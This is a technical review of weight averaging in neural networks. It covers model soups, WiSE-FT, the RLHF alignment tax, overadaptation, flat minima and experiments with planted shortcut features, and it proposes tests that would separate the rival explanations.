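Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, applied Model Stock to the pairs formed from 70 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. A substantial fraction of the merged models did worse than the better model in their pair on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. The merged models that improved on both came from a subset of pairs whose updates were well aligned. Two updates may differ because the models learned different useful features, or because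 the updates interfere with each other.

Their own method, MonoSoup, looks for a similar distinction within the update of a single model. It treats each layer's update as a matrix and splits it by singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of separate directions, each with a strength σᵢ. MonoSoup divides these into k strong directions and a remainder of weak ones. It bases k on the effective rank:

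exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

If four directions are equally strong and the rest are zero, this gives 4. If one direction is far stronger than the others, it gives a number close to 1.

MonoSoup then gives the strong and weak parts separate coefficients, which can vary from layer to layer. The coefficients depend on how quickly the strengths decline and on how much of the update is in the weak part. The method needs no data and has no settings to choose.

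Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues interpret the strong directions as the main adaptation to the new task and the weak ones as a mixture of noise and information that helps on shifted data. When they removed the weak directions from models fine-tuned on ImageNet, accuracy fell substantially on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, even when the remaining directions had 95% of the update's energy (the sum of the squared strengths). A direction's strength is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to remove.

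They report that MonoSoup raises mean accuracy on shifted data by about 1% for the strongest baseline and by up to 8% for weaker fine-tuned models, and that combining it with WiSE-FT further improves the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted data. These gains suggest that a single factor like λ, or a single α, is too crude to describe the imbalance. The gains don't show that overconfidence is the underlying problem, because MonoSoup measures the size of weight changes, and a large change doesn't necessarily make the network overconfident.

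## Feature diversity in the averaging of language models

Researchers validated weight averaging on image models before applying it to language models, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). It is now an ordinary step in training. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), for example, the developers adapted a model to Wolof, a West African language, then averaged it with the original so that it would forget less of what it already knew. They chose the weights, 0.6 and 0.4, by trying several, which requires no theory of why averaging works. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to provide such a theory, based on feature diversity. The first author also led the work on image classifiers.

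### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Further training then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. In the process it tends to lose other abilities, and this loss is the alignment tax. OpenAI's researchers reported a significant one when they developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

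Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions, then applied RLHF and averaged the weights from before and after RLHF. Because the starting point θ₀ already follows instructions, the two endpoints are more alike than CLIP and its fine-tuned copy. The researchers measured alignment by reward and the alignment tax by scores on reading comprehension, commonsense questions and translation.

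They used three RLHF algorithms. Their main one, rejection sampling, generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, keeps the best-scoring answer to each, fine-tunes on those, and repeats. PPO uses reinforcement learning to maximise the reward directly, and DPO learns from the preference pairs without a reward model.

Any method that limits how much training changes the model can reduce the alignment tax, but it may also reduce the reward, so methods should be compared by how much reward they give up for the abilities they preserve. Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights or outputs, and LoRA, which restricts training to a small low-rank update. Averaging gave the best trade-off overall. It also did much better than the penalty PPO usually applies to keep the model close to the starting model.

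One competitor was experience replay, which mixes some of the original pretraining text into RLHF. Even with four times as much replayed text as alignment data, it beat averaging only on reading comprehension. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Speciality vs Generality*, an earlier version of the alignment-tax paper, had compared similar methods without RLHF. In the later version they suggest that replay covered too little of the pretraining data. Four times 400 million tokens is 1.6 billion, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion used in pretraining. (The paper gives 0.03%, which is the share for 400 million.)

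The OpenLLaMA trade-offs are plotted as curves, but the earlier version gives some numbers for Galactica-1.3B, a language model for science. Fine-tuning it on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, lowered the log-likelihood of reference answers to general instructions from about −255 to −310, where values closer to zero are better. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones recovered most of this loss, raising the log-likelihood above −270, while medical performance stayed about the same. After fine-tuning on PubMedQA, another medical dataset, averaging raised the log-likelihood from about −290 to −270.

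Averaging was not always best. On PubMedQA, LoRA learned the medical task easily and preserved instruction-following better than averaging did. On MedMCQA, LoRA struggled to learn the task and did worse than averaging.

### The toy model with two tasks

The theory for language models simplifies the toy model that Lin and colleagues built for image classifiers. It keeps the mask and the linear classifier but makes all features "weak", meaning that each behaves like a spurious feature in the earlier model.

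Suppose one model performs task a and another performs task b. Each uses n weak features, and they share n_o of them. In the first case, the two tasks have the same set of classes. Proposition 5.1 in the paper then gives these accuracies:

each model alone: F( (1 − p)√n )

their average: F( (1 − p)√2 · n / √(n + n_o) )

F is increasing, so the average is better unless the models share all their features, and it is best when they share none. This is the diversification argument again. But the formula seems to be the wrong one. Lin and colleagues define the average as weight averaging, while the expression they use matches the image-classifier paper's result for output averaging. Its result for weight averaging gives

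F( (1 − p)√2 · (n + n_o) / √(n + 7n_o) )

The table shows what this does to the number inside F, as a multiple of its value for one model alone.

| Features the models share | Formula as printed | Formula for weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 25% | 1.26 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the correct formula, the benefit of averaging disappears once the models share half their features, and with more overlap averaging is very slightly harmful. A language model before and after RLHF probably shares well over half. The theory may therefore predict almost no gain from diversity in the setting it was written for.

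In the second case, the tasks have no classes in common. The classifier for task b then has no weights for the classes of task a, so it can't add evidence about them, and Lin and colleagues conclude that averaging brings no gain. (Their proof omits a cross term. Including it turns the zero into a small loss when the models share some but not all of their features.)

A gain of zero means that the averaged model matches the specialist on each task. A single network that matched both specialists would have no alignment tax. The second case is therefore too optimistic about real models, which lose some reward when averaging restores enough of their other abilities.

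Lin and colleagues apply the two cases to the layers of a transformer. Lower layers compute fairly general properties of text that many tasks can use, so they resemble the first case. Upper layers are more specialised and resemble the second. Averaging should therefore help most in the lower layers.

The argument is looser for language models than for images. A layer in the middle of a network has no classes, only vectors that later layers use. Even at the output, a language model chooses one token after another, and many continuations may be equally good, so there is no single label for a feature to indicate. There is also no agreed list of spurious features in text. An answer's length or confident tone might be one, if people tend to prefer such answers whether or not they are correct, but length is sometimes a sign of a thorough answer. The general idea that two networks can hold different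 partial evidence still applies, but the explanation of why weight averaging might beat output averaging does not, because it requires the models to share invariant features. With only weak features, output averaging is better whenever the models share some but not all of them.

### Different ratios for different layers

To test the prediction about layers, Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three parts and averaged different parts separately. They report benefits from averaging the lower layers, as predicted. They also tried small departures from a uniform ratio, such as lowering it by 0.1 in the top part or the top two parts. Some of these consistently beat uniform averaging across benchmarks.

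The result shows that layers differ, but feature diversity is only one possible reason. RLHF may change the lower layers in ways that contribute little to the reward. Undoing those changes would then restore old abilities with little loss of reward, even if the two models had no useful differences to combine.

Their method, heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), searches for good ratios automatically:

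1. Train the model with RLHF in the usual way.
2. Have it answer the RLHF prompts, and sample about 2,000 answers from the 5,000 with the highest rewards.
3. Divide the layers into K parts, each with its own averaging ratio.
4. Adjust the ratios so that the averaged model gives those answers the highest possible probability, while holding the overall amount of averaging fixed.

The third and fourth steps use a formula that turns unrestricted numbers sᵢ into ratios:

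αᵢ = α · (σ(sᵢ) + ε) / Σⱼ(σ(sⱼ) + ε)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and a larger ε keeps the ratios closer together. With three parts and ε = 1, each ratio lies between 0.2α and 0.5α. As printed, the ratios add up to α, so three equal ratios would each be α/3. The formula is probably missing a factor of K, since a penalty that Lin and colleagues also tried pulls each ratio toward α.

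HMA improved on uniform averaging for all three RLHF algorithms, and Lin and colleagues extended the results to the larger Mistral-7B. At α = 0.2, both kinds of averaging reduced the tax without reducing alignment performance.

HMA has the advantage of needing no data from the tasks it is meant to protect. A rival method, AdaMerging, learned 26 separate ratios from reading-comprehension data and then did poorly on commonsense questions. But HMA's objective includes no measure of forgetting. It maximises reward for a fixed amount of averaging and relies on that amount to preserve the model's other abilities, although the layer experiment suggests that where the averaging happens matters too. Because HMA never measures or rewards diversity, it could work well even if the diversity theory is false.

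### Overadaptation

In *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) explain the benefit of averaging differently. Two of them, Yifan Hao and Tong Zhang, had also worked on the image-classifier theory. The team observed that averaging a language model with its fine-tuned copy can improve performance even on the fine-tuning task. They argue that fine-tuning moves the weights in a useful direction but also fits noise in the data, and that averaging reduces both effects.

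A single parameter is enough to show the idea. Let its best value for the new task be 2 units from its pretrained value, and let fine-tuning find that value with random error of variance 1. The expected squared error is 4 for the pretrained model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. If the average moves a fraction τ of the way, its error is

4(1 − τ)² + τ²

The first term is the bias from adapting too little, and the second is the variance from fitting noise. At τ = 0.8 the total is 0.8, lower than for either model. At τ = 0.5 it is 1.25, so an equal average would be worse than the fine-tuned model. This calculation involves no spurious features or distribution shift.

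Hao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression with more parameters than examples. In their setting, pretraining data vary in so many directions that noise can spread out harmlessly, but fine-tuning data vary in far fewer, so fitting their noise is harmful. They also consider fine-tuning with a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the pretrained weights, as a stand-in for early stopping.

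The main theorem has three parts. A suitable penalty lowers the error on the new task. Averaging, with a suitable τ, lowers the combined error on the old and new tasks further. And averaging lowers the error on the new task alone provided that

λ < λ′ = σ̃² / (nζ₂)

where σ̃² is the variance of the noise in the fine-tuning data, n is the number of examples, and ζ₂ measures how far the new task's true parameters depart from what the two tasks share.

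The last condition is quite restrictive. The theorem guarantees a gain for τ between a threshold τ′(λ) and 1, but when λ = λ′ the threshold is exactly 1, so the range is empty. In this model, averaging helps on the new task because the penalty was too weak, and a well-chosen penalty would have the same effect. Hao and colleagues describe averaging as more effective than regularization, but for the new task alone, the theorem supports this only when the penalty is too weak. The case for averaging is better when the old task matters too, because that part of the theorem holds for penalties up to 2λ′.

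Their simulations fit this reading. To test performance on the new task, they set λ to 10⁻⁷, reasoning that the best value is hard to find in practice. With their noise and task settings, λ′ is 0.025 for 40 examples.

In the experiments on real models, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Dolly, a dataset of instructions and answers, penalizing either the size of the weights or their distance from the pretrained weights. They then averaged the fine-tuned models with the pretrained ones. The scores come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

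| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on size | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| The same, averaged | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on distance | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| The same, averaged | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging helped in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.29 points. Five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.06, so the smallest gain could easily be due to chance, but gains in all six comparisons probably aren't. With LoRA, averaging raised the MT-Bench score from 5.83 to 5.99 and barely changed the scores on two tests of general knowledge and common sense.

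Hao and colleagues do not report an average of the pretrained model with the ordinary fine-tuned one, which is the comparison that would test the theory best. Overadaptation should be worst when fine-tuning has no penalty, so averaging should help most there. They do show that MT-Bench scores fall quickly when ordinary fine-tuning continues for more epochs, which is good evidence of overfitting. Showing that the gain from averaging grows with overfitting would be better still.

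Overadaptation complements diversification more than it replaces it, because the two theories explain different errors. Unlike diversification, overadaptation could account for gains on unshifted data, such as the small gain on ImageNet itself. But the overadaptation theory is linear, so it doesn't distinguish weight averaging from output averaging, and it doesn't model cues whose meaning changes under shift.

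Both theories predict that an average can outperform its endpoints, so that result alone can't distinguish them. More fine-tuning data with cleaner labels should shrink the gain if overfitted noise is the cause. If the cause is a cue that holds throughout the fine-tuning data but fails elsewhere, more data of the same kind would not shrink the gain.

### Later evidence

Several later results on language models are compatible with one theory or both. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment can produce a model more accurate than either, while restoring much of the calibration lost during alignment. That loss of calibration resembles the overconfidence of fine-tuned CLIP. The result doesn't show whether the gain in accuracy comes from diverse features, less noise or better-balanced confidence.

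*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages an early and a late checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run. On mathematics problems, the averaged model was better both at solving a problem in one attempt and at solving it at least once in several. The late checkpoint had tended to repeat a single line of reasoning, and averaging restored some variety. However, "diversity" here refers to the answers a model generates, which is different from diversity of features, because a model could produce varied answers from one set of features or the same answer from many.

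*Disperse-Then-Merge* (2024) comes closer to the diversification idea. It hypothesizes that biases in instruction data cause part of the alignment tax. The method splits the data into portions, trains a model on each, and merges the models. It outperformed more elaborate methods on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. If each portion has its own biases, merging would dilute them, much as averaging dilutes spurious features such as grass and brown fur. But merging would also reduce noise from the smaller datasets, as the overadaptation theory predicts. Merging could do little about a bias that every portion shares.

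A search for tests from 2025 and 2026 found none that measures features directly in averaged language models. Multiple-choice benchmarks would be a reasonable place to start, because their fixed answers make it possible to count FalseFalseTrue cases. A stronger test would be to fine-tune two copies of a model, each on data where a different irrelevant phrase marks the right answer, then move the phrases to wrong answers and check whether either phrase misleads the averaged model.

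## Rival explanations and the conditions under which the theory fails

Diversification protects a model only if its spurious features fail on different inputs or point to different wrong classes. This holds in the toy model because each spurious feature is assumed to switch class independently of the others. Lin and colleagues study image classifiers but do not check this assumption on photographs, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

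### When cues fail together

In the example where two models each use two invariant and three spurious features, with none in common, a shift could make all six spurious features indicate "cow" on pictures of dogs. Each model would then have three points for "cow" and two for "dog". Averaging doubles both totals, so the prediction is still "cow".

Complete joint failure is an extreme case, and milder kinds of dependence have very different effects. The table gives accuracy at p = 0.9 for four patterns, calculated with the toy model's rules. Cues that switch together all take the same class, and separate groups switch independently.

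| Cues that switch together | Each model alone | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| The three that one model uses | 40.0% | 82.0% |
| Pairs, with one cue from each model | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| All six | 40.0% | 40.0% |

When one model's own cues depend on each other, that model is fragile and averaging becomes more valuable. The average fails only if both groups of cues indicate the same wrong class. If one group indicates "cow" and the other "camel", the correct class, "dog", still wins with four points against three for each of the others.

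Averaging two models has no benefit if their cues are dependent, even if the models use different features. This could plausibly happen with photographs. One model may associate cows with grass and the other may associate them with fences, but a farm has both. A photograph of a dog on a farm would then push both models toward "cow". Heat maps would show that the models rely on different parts of the picture, so even a perfect count of their shared features would overstate how much averaging can help.

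The FalseFalseTrue cases are some evidence against complete dependence, since they mostly require the two models to choose different wrong classes, but they don't show how close real cues come to independence. One could estimate this by comparing how often the two models choose the same wrong class with how often they would by chance.

The coloured-digit datasets cover only the two extremes. In MultiColorMNIST, every patch switches independently. SingleColorMNIST amounts to 32 patches that always switch together, and averaging gave no improvement on it. Real images presumably fall between the two, and it would be easy to make a version in which patches switch in groups.

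### The worst case

Joint failure also rules out any worst-case guarantee. Lin and colleagues accept this but reply that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic. Under it, a single model and an average are equally unsafe because both use spurious features, so it can't explain why averages score higher on so many benchmarks.

The reply is sound for benchmark scores, but it does not answer the worst-case objection, which was about safety in unfamiliar conditions. Replacing the worst case with an average over shifts also requires an assumption about which shifts are likely. The toy model assumes that cues switch independently, which is doubtful because someone who wants the model to fail would not choose a shift that way.

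Another limitation is that the toy model's results are averaged over possible shifts, each of which fixes what each cue indicates for a whole class of images. Leaving ties aside, at p = 0.9 there is a 2.7% chance of a shift under which a single model misclassifies nearly every dog as a cow. For the averaged model, the chance is 0.5%. When such a shift occurs, however, the averaged model also gets nearly every dog wrong, so the lower probability offers little reassurance to someone who will use the model in only one new place.

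Worst-case results on real data are scarce. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) compared single fine-tuned models with a weight average of five. Averaging raised mean accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet from 56.5% to 60.0%. On CivilComments, where a model must classify online comments as toxic or not, accuracy on the demographic group for which the model did worst was 63.6% for the single model and 62.5% for the average.

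The drop is small and may be noise, especially since the authors call this experiment preliminary. Still, one would expect such a result if all five models had learned the same misleading association from the same comments.

### Cues that both models inherit

The two models in WiSE-FT can share misleading cues, because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model. If CLIP associates grass with cows, fine-tuning on ImageNet would probably do little to weaken that association, since most cows in ImageNet probably stand on grass.

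In the toy model, if the two models being averaged use the same three spurious features but each has its own two invariant features, output averaging leaves accuracy at 86.5%, while weight averaging lowers it to 67.6%. Weight averaging does worse because it keeps the shared spurious features at full strength and reduces the unshared invariant ones to a quarter of their strength. Real models also inherit invariant features, so WiSE-FT should not do this badly.

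The best evidence on shared cues comes from language models. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older language model, to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They planted shortcuts in part of the training data by inserting special tokens that determined the label. With one shortcut, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. They trained each model until it followed its planted shortcut more than 95% of the time.

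In one experiment, two models each learned a shared rule and one rule of their own. The average of their weights still followed the shared rule, with a small loss of accuracy, but mostly stopped following the other two. Zaman and colleagues conclude that averaging can remove an unwanted feature only if the models don't share it. For WiSE-FT, this means averaging won't remove misleading associations that fine-tuning leaves in place.

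### When the zero-shot model is weak

The toy model also predicts that averaging fails when one model is much weaker than the other. Suppose two models use the same number of spurious features and share no features at all. The approximate formulas then imply that the average beats the stronger model only if

S₂ / S₁ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

where S = (1 − p)n_s + n_v is a model's average lead for the true class, and S₁ belongs to the stronger model.

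In an example from Lin and colleagues, the stronger model has 5 invariant and 20 spurious features at p = 0.9, so S₁ is 7. Averaging it with a partner that has 20 spurious features and no invariant ones (S₂ = 2) lowers accuracy. Giving the partner one invariant feature raises S₂ to 3, just enough for averaging to help. Averaging can therefore help even when the partner is much weaker, provided the partner has learned something reliable.

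Aminbeidokhti and colleagues provide data relevant to this prediction. They fine-tuned CLIP on two benchmarks, DomainNet and iWildCam, and applied WiSE-FT with α = 0.5. DomainNet shows the same kinds of objects in several styles, and they trained on one style and tested on others. iWildCam consists of pictures from wildlife cameras, and its shifted test set uses pictures from new cameras. DomainNet results are accuracies in percent, and iWildCam results are F1 scores out of 100.

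| Shifted test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, trained on real images | 65.8 | 60.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet, trained on sketches | 72.8 | 62.4 | 75.2 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 12.7 | 36.4 | 31.1 |

(The paper calls the iWildCam measure macro-F1 in one table and micro-F1 in another. The zero-shot scores are identical in both, so the measure is probably the same.)

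The weight-averaged model beat both original models on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but did worse than the fine-tuned model on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP is very weak. With six other fine-tuning methods, WiSE-FT also raised every score on DomainNet and lowered every score on iWildCam.

This seems to support the weak-partner prediction, but Wortsman and colleagues found that the equal average beat both models on what appears to be the same wildlife benchmark. The zero-shot model's score was 39% of the fine-tuned model's in their experiment and 35% in the later one. Similarly weak partners gave opposite results, so something else must matter, such as model size or the fine-tuning method.

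A low zero-shot score also doesn't mean that a model has poor features. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained a new final layer on CLIP's unchanged image features, and the resulting model scored 24.7 on the new cameras, about twice the zero-shot score. CLIP evidently had useful features for these animals that weren't used when it classified images by matching them to captions. The theory is about features, so testing it requires a better measure of a partner's strength than the zero-shot score.

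The LoRA results also fit the prediction poorly. The LoRA model scored 35.9 before averaging, almost the same as the ordinary fine-tuned model, and both were averaged with the same zero-shot CLIP. Yet averaging lowered the LoRA model's score by 12.7 points, compared with 5.3 for the ordinary fine-tuned model, and the weakness of zero-shot CLIP can't explain that difference.

Several other accounts predict a loss on iWildCam. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues argue that staying close to the pretrained weights is harmful when a task requires a lot of adaptation. The explanation under the overadaptation theory would be much the same, since the harm from halving a large and useful update can outweigh the benefit of reducing noise. If averaging works by following whichever model is right, a zero-shot model that is rarely right contributes little. Under all of these accounts, a larger α, which gives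 the zero-shot model less weight, might also have removed the loss.

### Flat minima

Another kind of explanation is based on the shape of the loss surface rather than on features. Cha and colleagues gave the best-known version in 2021 with SWAD, a method that averages weights along a single training run. A minimum is flat if the loss changes little when the weights change a little. Distribution shift moves the loss surface, so weights that were at the minimum end up slightly off it. If the minimum moves by a distance δ, the loss at the old weights rises by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature. The loss therefore rises less when the curvature is lower, and averaging may find a point where it is.

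A clear advantage of this account is that it allows for weight averaging to beat output averaging, because only weight averaging moves the model to a new point on the loss surface. It also predicts that the benefit depends on the curvature of that surface and not on how many cues the models use.

Lin and colleagues dismiss the flatness account fairly quickly. They repeat Ramé and colleagues' objections that SWAD's theoretical limit on the error is uncontrolled and that flatness fails to explain many experimental results.

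A comparison of averaging methods by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues poses a more concrete difficulty for the theory. On shifted data, averaging the weights from five separate runs did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but a moving average of the weights from one run did not.

| Shifted test | Fine-tuned | Average along one run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, mean | 61.5 | 61.6 | 65.0 |
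| ImageNet variants, mean | 56.5 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| iWildCam | 36.4 | 34.2 | 37.6 |

Models from separate runs have more chance to differ, so the comparison favours explanations based on differences between models. It isn't decisive, because points along one run may be too close together for their average to reach a flatter region, and the comparison used a moving average rather than SWAD itself. Measuring the curvature for both kinds of average would help separate the explanations.

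Flatness also fits WiSE-FT poorly. In the usual account, several models lie around the edge of one valley in the loss, and their average lies near the centre. WiSE-FT averages a fine-tuned model with the zero-shot model, which is not at a minimum of the ImageNet loss, since fine-tuning lowers that loss so much. The midpoint between the two should be partway up the slope.

### Variance between models

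Ramé and colleagues proposed a statistical explanation in 2022 with DiWA, short for diverse weight averaging. It applies to M models that come from the same training procedure and differ only by chance. As Aminbeidokhti and colleagues restate it, the expected error of their weight average on shifted data is

bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance + locality term

Bias is the error in the models' typical prediction. Variance measures how much predictions change from one training run to another, and covariance measures how much two models' predictions deviate from the typical one in the same direction. The locality term grows with the squared distance between the models' weights.

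For two models, each with a variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.2 between them, averaging reduces the variable part of the error from 1 to 0.6. If the covariance is also 1, averaging doesn't reduce it at all. This is the problem of joint failure again, but this formula accounts for it explicitly instead of assuming it doesn't happen.

Lin and colleagues object that this analysis explains only the reduction in variance, not the overall accuracy of an average. The objection seems overstated, because much of what they call diversification is variance in this sense. If one training run learns the grass and another the fur, their errors differ and averaging reduces them. Averaging does not reduce the error when every run learns the grass, because that error is part of the bias.

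They also object, fairly, that the analysis can't distinguish weight averaging from output averaging. The locality term allows the two methods to differ when the models are far apart, but it doesn't predict which will do better.

A third difficulty is that the formula above doesn't cover WiSE-FT, which averages two models produced by different procedures. The models therefore have different biases, which may partly cancel. The diversification theory does cover this case.

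The variance account predicts that averaging helps more when models disagree more, whether they disagree about good features or bad ones. GMixout, which Aminbeidokhti and colleagues designed using the variance formula, provides some support. It trains a random tenth of the weights at a time and blends the result into a running average. The networks disagreed more when each random selection was kept for 100 steps instead of one, and longer intervals also raised accuracy on shifted data. When trained on DomainNet sketches, GMixout scored 75.3%, compared with 68.3% for a version that trained all the weights throughout. But the random selection also limits how much of the model each step can change, so greater disagreement may not be the only reason for the gain.

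### Keeping what the models share

The last rival explanation comes closest to contradicting diversification. On this view, averaging keeps what the models have in common and removes the rest, so it helps by discarding the mistakes unique to each model.

Zaman and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. When they averaged two models with different planted rules, the averaged model stopped following both rules but classified ordinary reviews as well as before. When they averaged six, accuracy fell to around chance on all the planted rules and was slightly but significantly higher on ordinary reviews than for the individual models. A single model trained on all the data still followed most of the rules. They also found that different models tend to store shared knowledge in similar weights and unshared knowledge in different ones, which would explain why averaging affects the two differently.

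Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues extended weight averaging to reward models in *WARM* (2024). What averaging preserves matters here because a language model trained on a reward will exploit any mistake in it. If one reward model overvalues long answers and another overvalues a confident tone, averaging should weaken both preferences, but if both models overvalue long answers, that preference will survive.

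Under both views, averaging weakens cues that only one model uses. The views differ on whether the weakened cues still contribute to the prediction. According to the diversification theory, they do, and together they provide useful evidence. If averaging erases them instead, diversifying these cues cannot explain the robustness.

The planted-rule scores can't distinguish erasing the rule from weakening it, though they seem to show erasure. The planted tokens determined the label of each test review, regardless of the review's content. A model that ignored the tokens and judged the content would be right about half the time, the same as guessing. Suppose a token adds 1.5 to one label's score and the review's content adds 1 to the other's. The original model follows the token. If averaging halves the token's effect to 0.75 and leaves the content's effect at 1, the new model follows the content.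 Its accuracy on the rule falls to chance even though the token keeps half its effect.

In other experiments in the same paper, averaging looks more like it weakened the biases. Zaman and colleagues trained one tweet classifier on data that linked the label to the author's age and another on data that linked it to gender. They measured bias as the difference in predictions between demographic groups. Averaging the two classifiers reduced the age bias from 0.185 to 0.063 and the gender bias from 0.122 to 0.047, so roughly a third of each remained.

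They also fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on news articles. Each copy was trained on 1,000 articles shared by all three and 2,000 of its own. On their measure of memorization, a score of 1 means no more memorization than in the original GPT-2, and lower scores mean more. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The averaged model scored 0.24 on the shared articles and about 0.66 on the unshared ones, so averaging removed much, but not all, of the memorization of the unshared articles.

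One experiment, on two overlapping rules, does favour erasure. Zaman and colleagues report that one rule replaced the other partway between the models and that the average almost never used both at once, whereas diversification requires weakened cues to add up. But the experiment covered only one pair of rules, and one rule was a special case of the other, so the result is hard to interpret.

The toy model contains both effects, and its weakening of unshared features is a milder version of what Zaman and colleagues describe. In the example of the brown dog on grass, the weakening of the grass and fur features fully explains the result, whether one calls it diversification or forgetting. FalseFalseTrue cases therefore can't separate the two views.

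Weight averaging may still predict correctly in some cases where diversification fails because the models' spurious features all mislead together. Suppose two models share both of their invariant features, which indicate "dog", and none of their three spurious ones. After weight averaging, the invariant features are worth 2 points and the six spurious features are worth 6 × ¼ = 1.5, so the average predicts "dog" even if all six spurious features indicate "cow". Output averaging gives the spurious features 3 points, so it predicts "cow". Weight averaging is protected here because the models share their invariant features, and it would be protected just as well if each model had only one spurious feature.

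The two views also differ on models that share no features. In the diversification theory, this is the best case for averaging. If averaging erased every feature the models don't share, as the other view holds, the averaged model would have no features left and would predict no better than chance.

The experiments on planted rules don't settle the matter, because each review contained tokens for only one rule. Since many weak cues could not outweigh one another within a review, the experiments test whether single cues weaken, but not whether having many cues helps.

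### Measurements that would separate the accounts

A fairly small extension of the same experiment could fill this gap. Each review would contain tokens for a dozen or more rules. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a pretrained model, each to learn a chosen set of rules, and then compare weight averaging with output averaging on reviews where some tokens indicate the wrong label.

They should measure a rule's influence by removing its tokens and recording the change in the model's scores, as Lin and colleagues did with the coloured patches. This would show how much influence remains after averaging, which accuracy alone does not. The accounts then make different predictions:

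| Measurement | Diversification | Variance between models | Keeping only what is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence left to a cue that one model uses | A quarter to a half | About half | Almost none |
| Gain when both models' cues fail together | Small or none | Small or none | Large |
| Gain when the models differ only in good features | None from spurious cues | Depends on how much they disagree | None, and possibly a loss |

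The last row applies only if good features are sometimes missing, like the headlights and wheels in Allen-Zhu and Li's account. Otherwise the two models would make the same predictions and no method could gain anything.

Researchers could test the flat-minima explanation by measuring the curvature of the loss at each averaged model and comparing models with equal curvature. If flatness causes the robustness, these models should be equally robust regardless of how many cues they use. If the use of many cues causes it, their robustness should still depend on the number of separate cues.

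An experiment with BERT would not reproduce WiSE-FT exactly, because BERT has no zero-shot classifier to average with the fine-tuned model. A closer test would train a small version of CLIP on captioned images with planted cues, then fine-tune it on images with some of the same cues and some new ones. The experimenters would then know which cues could have come from pre-training and which could have come only from fine-tuning.
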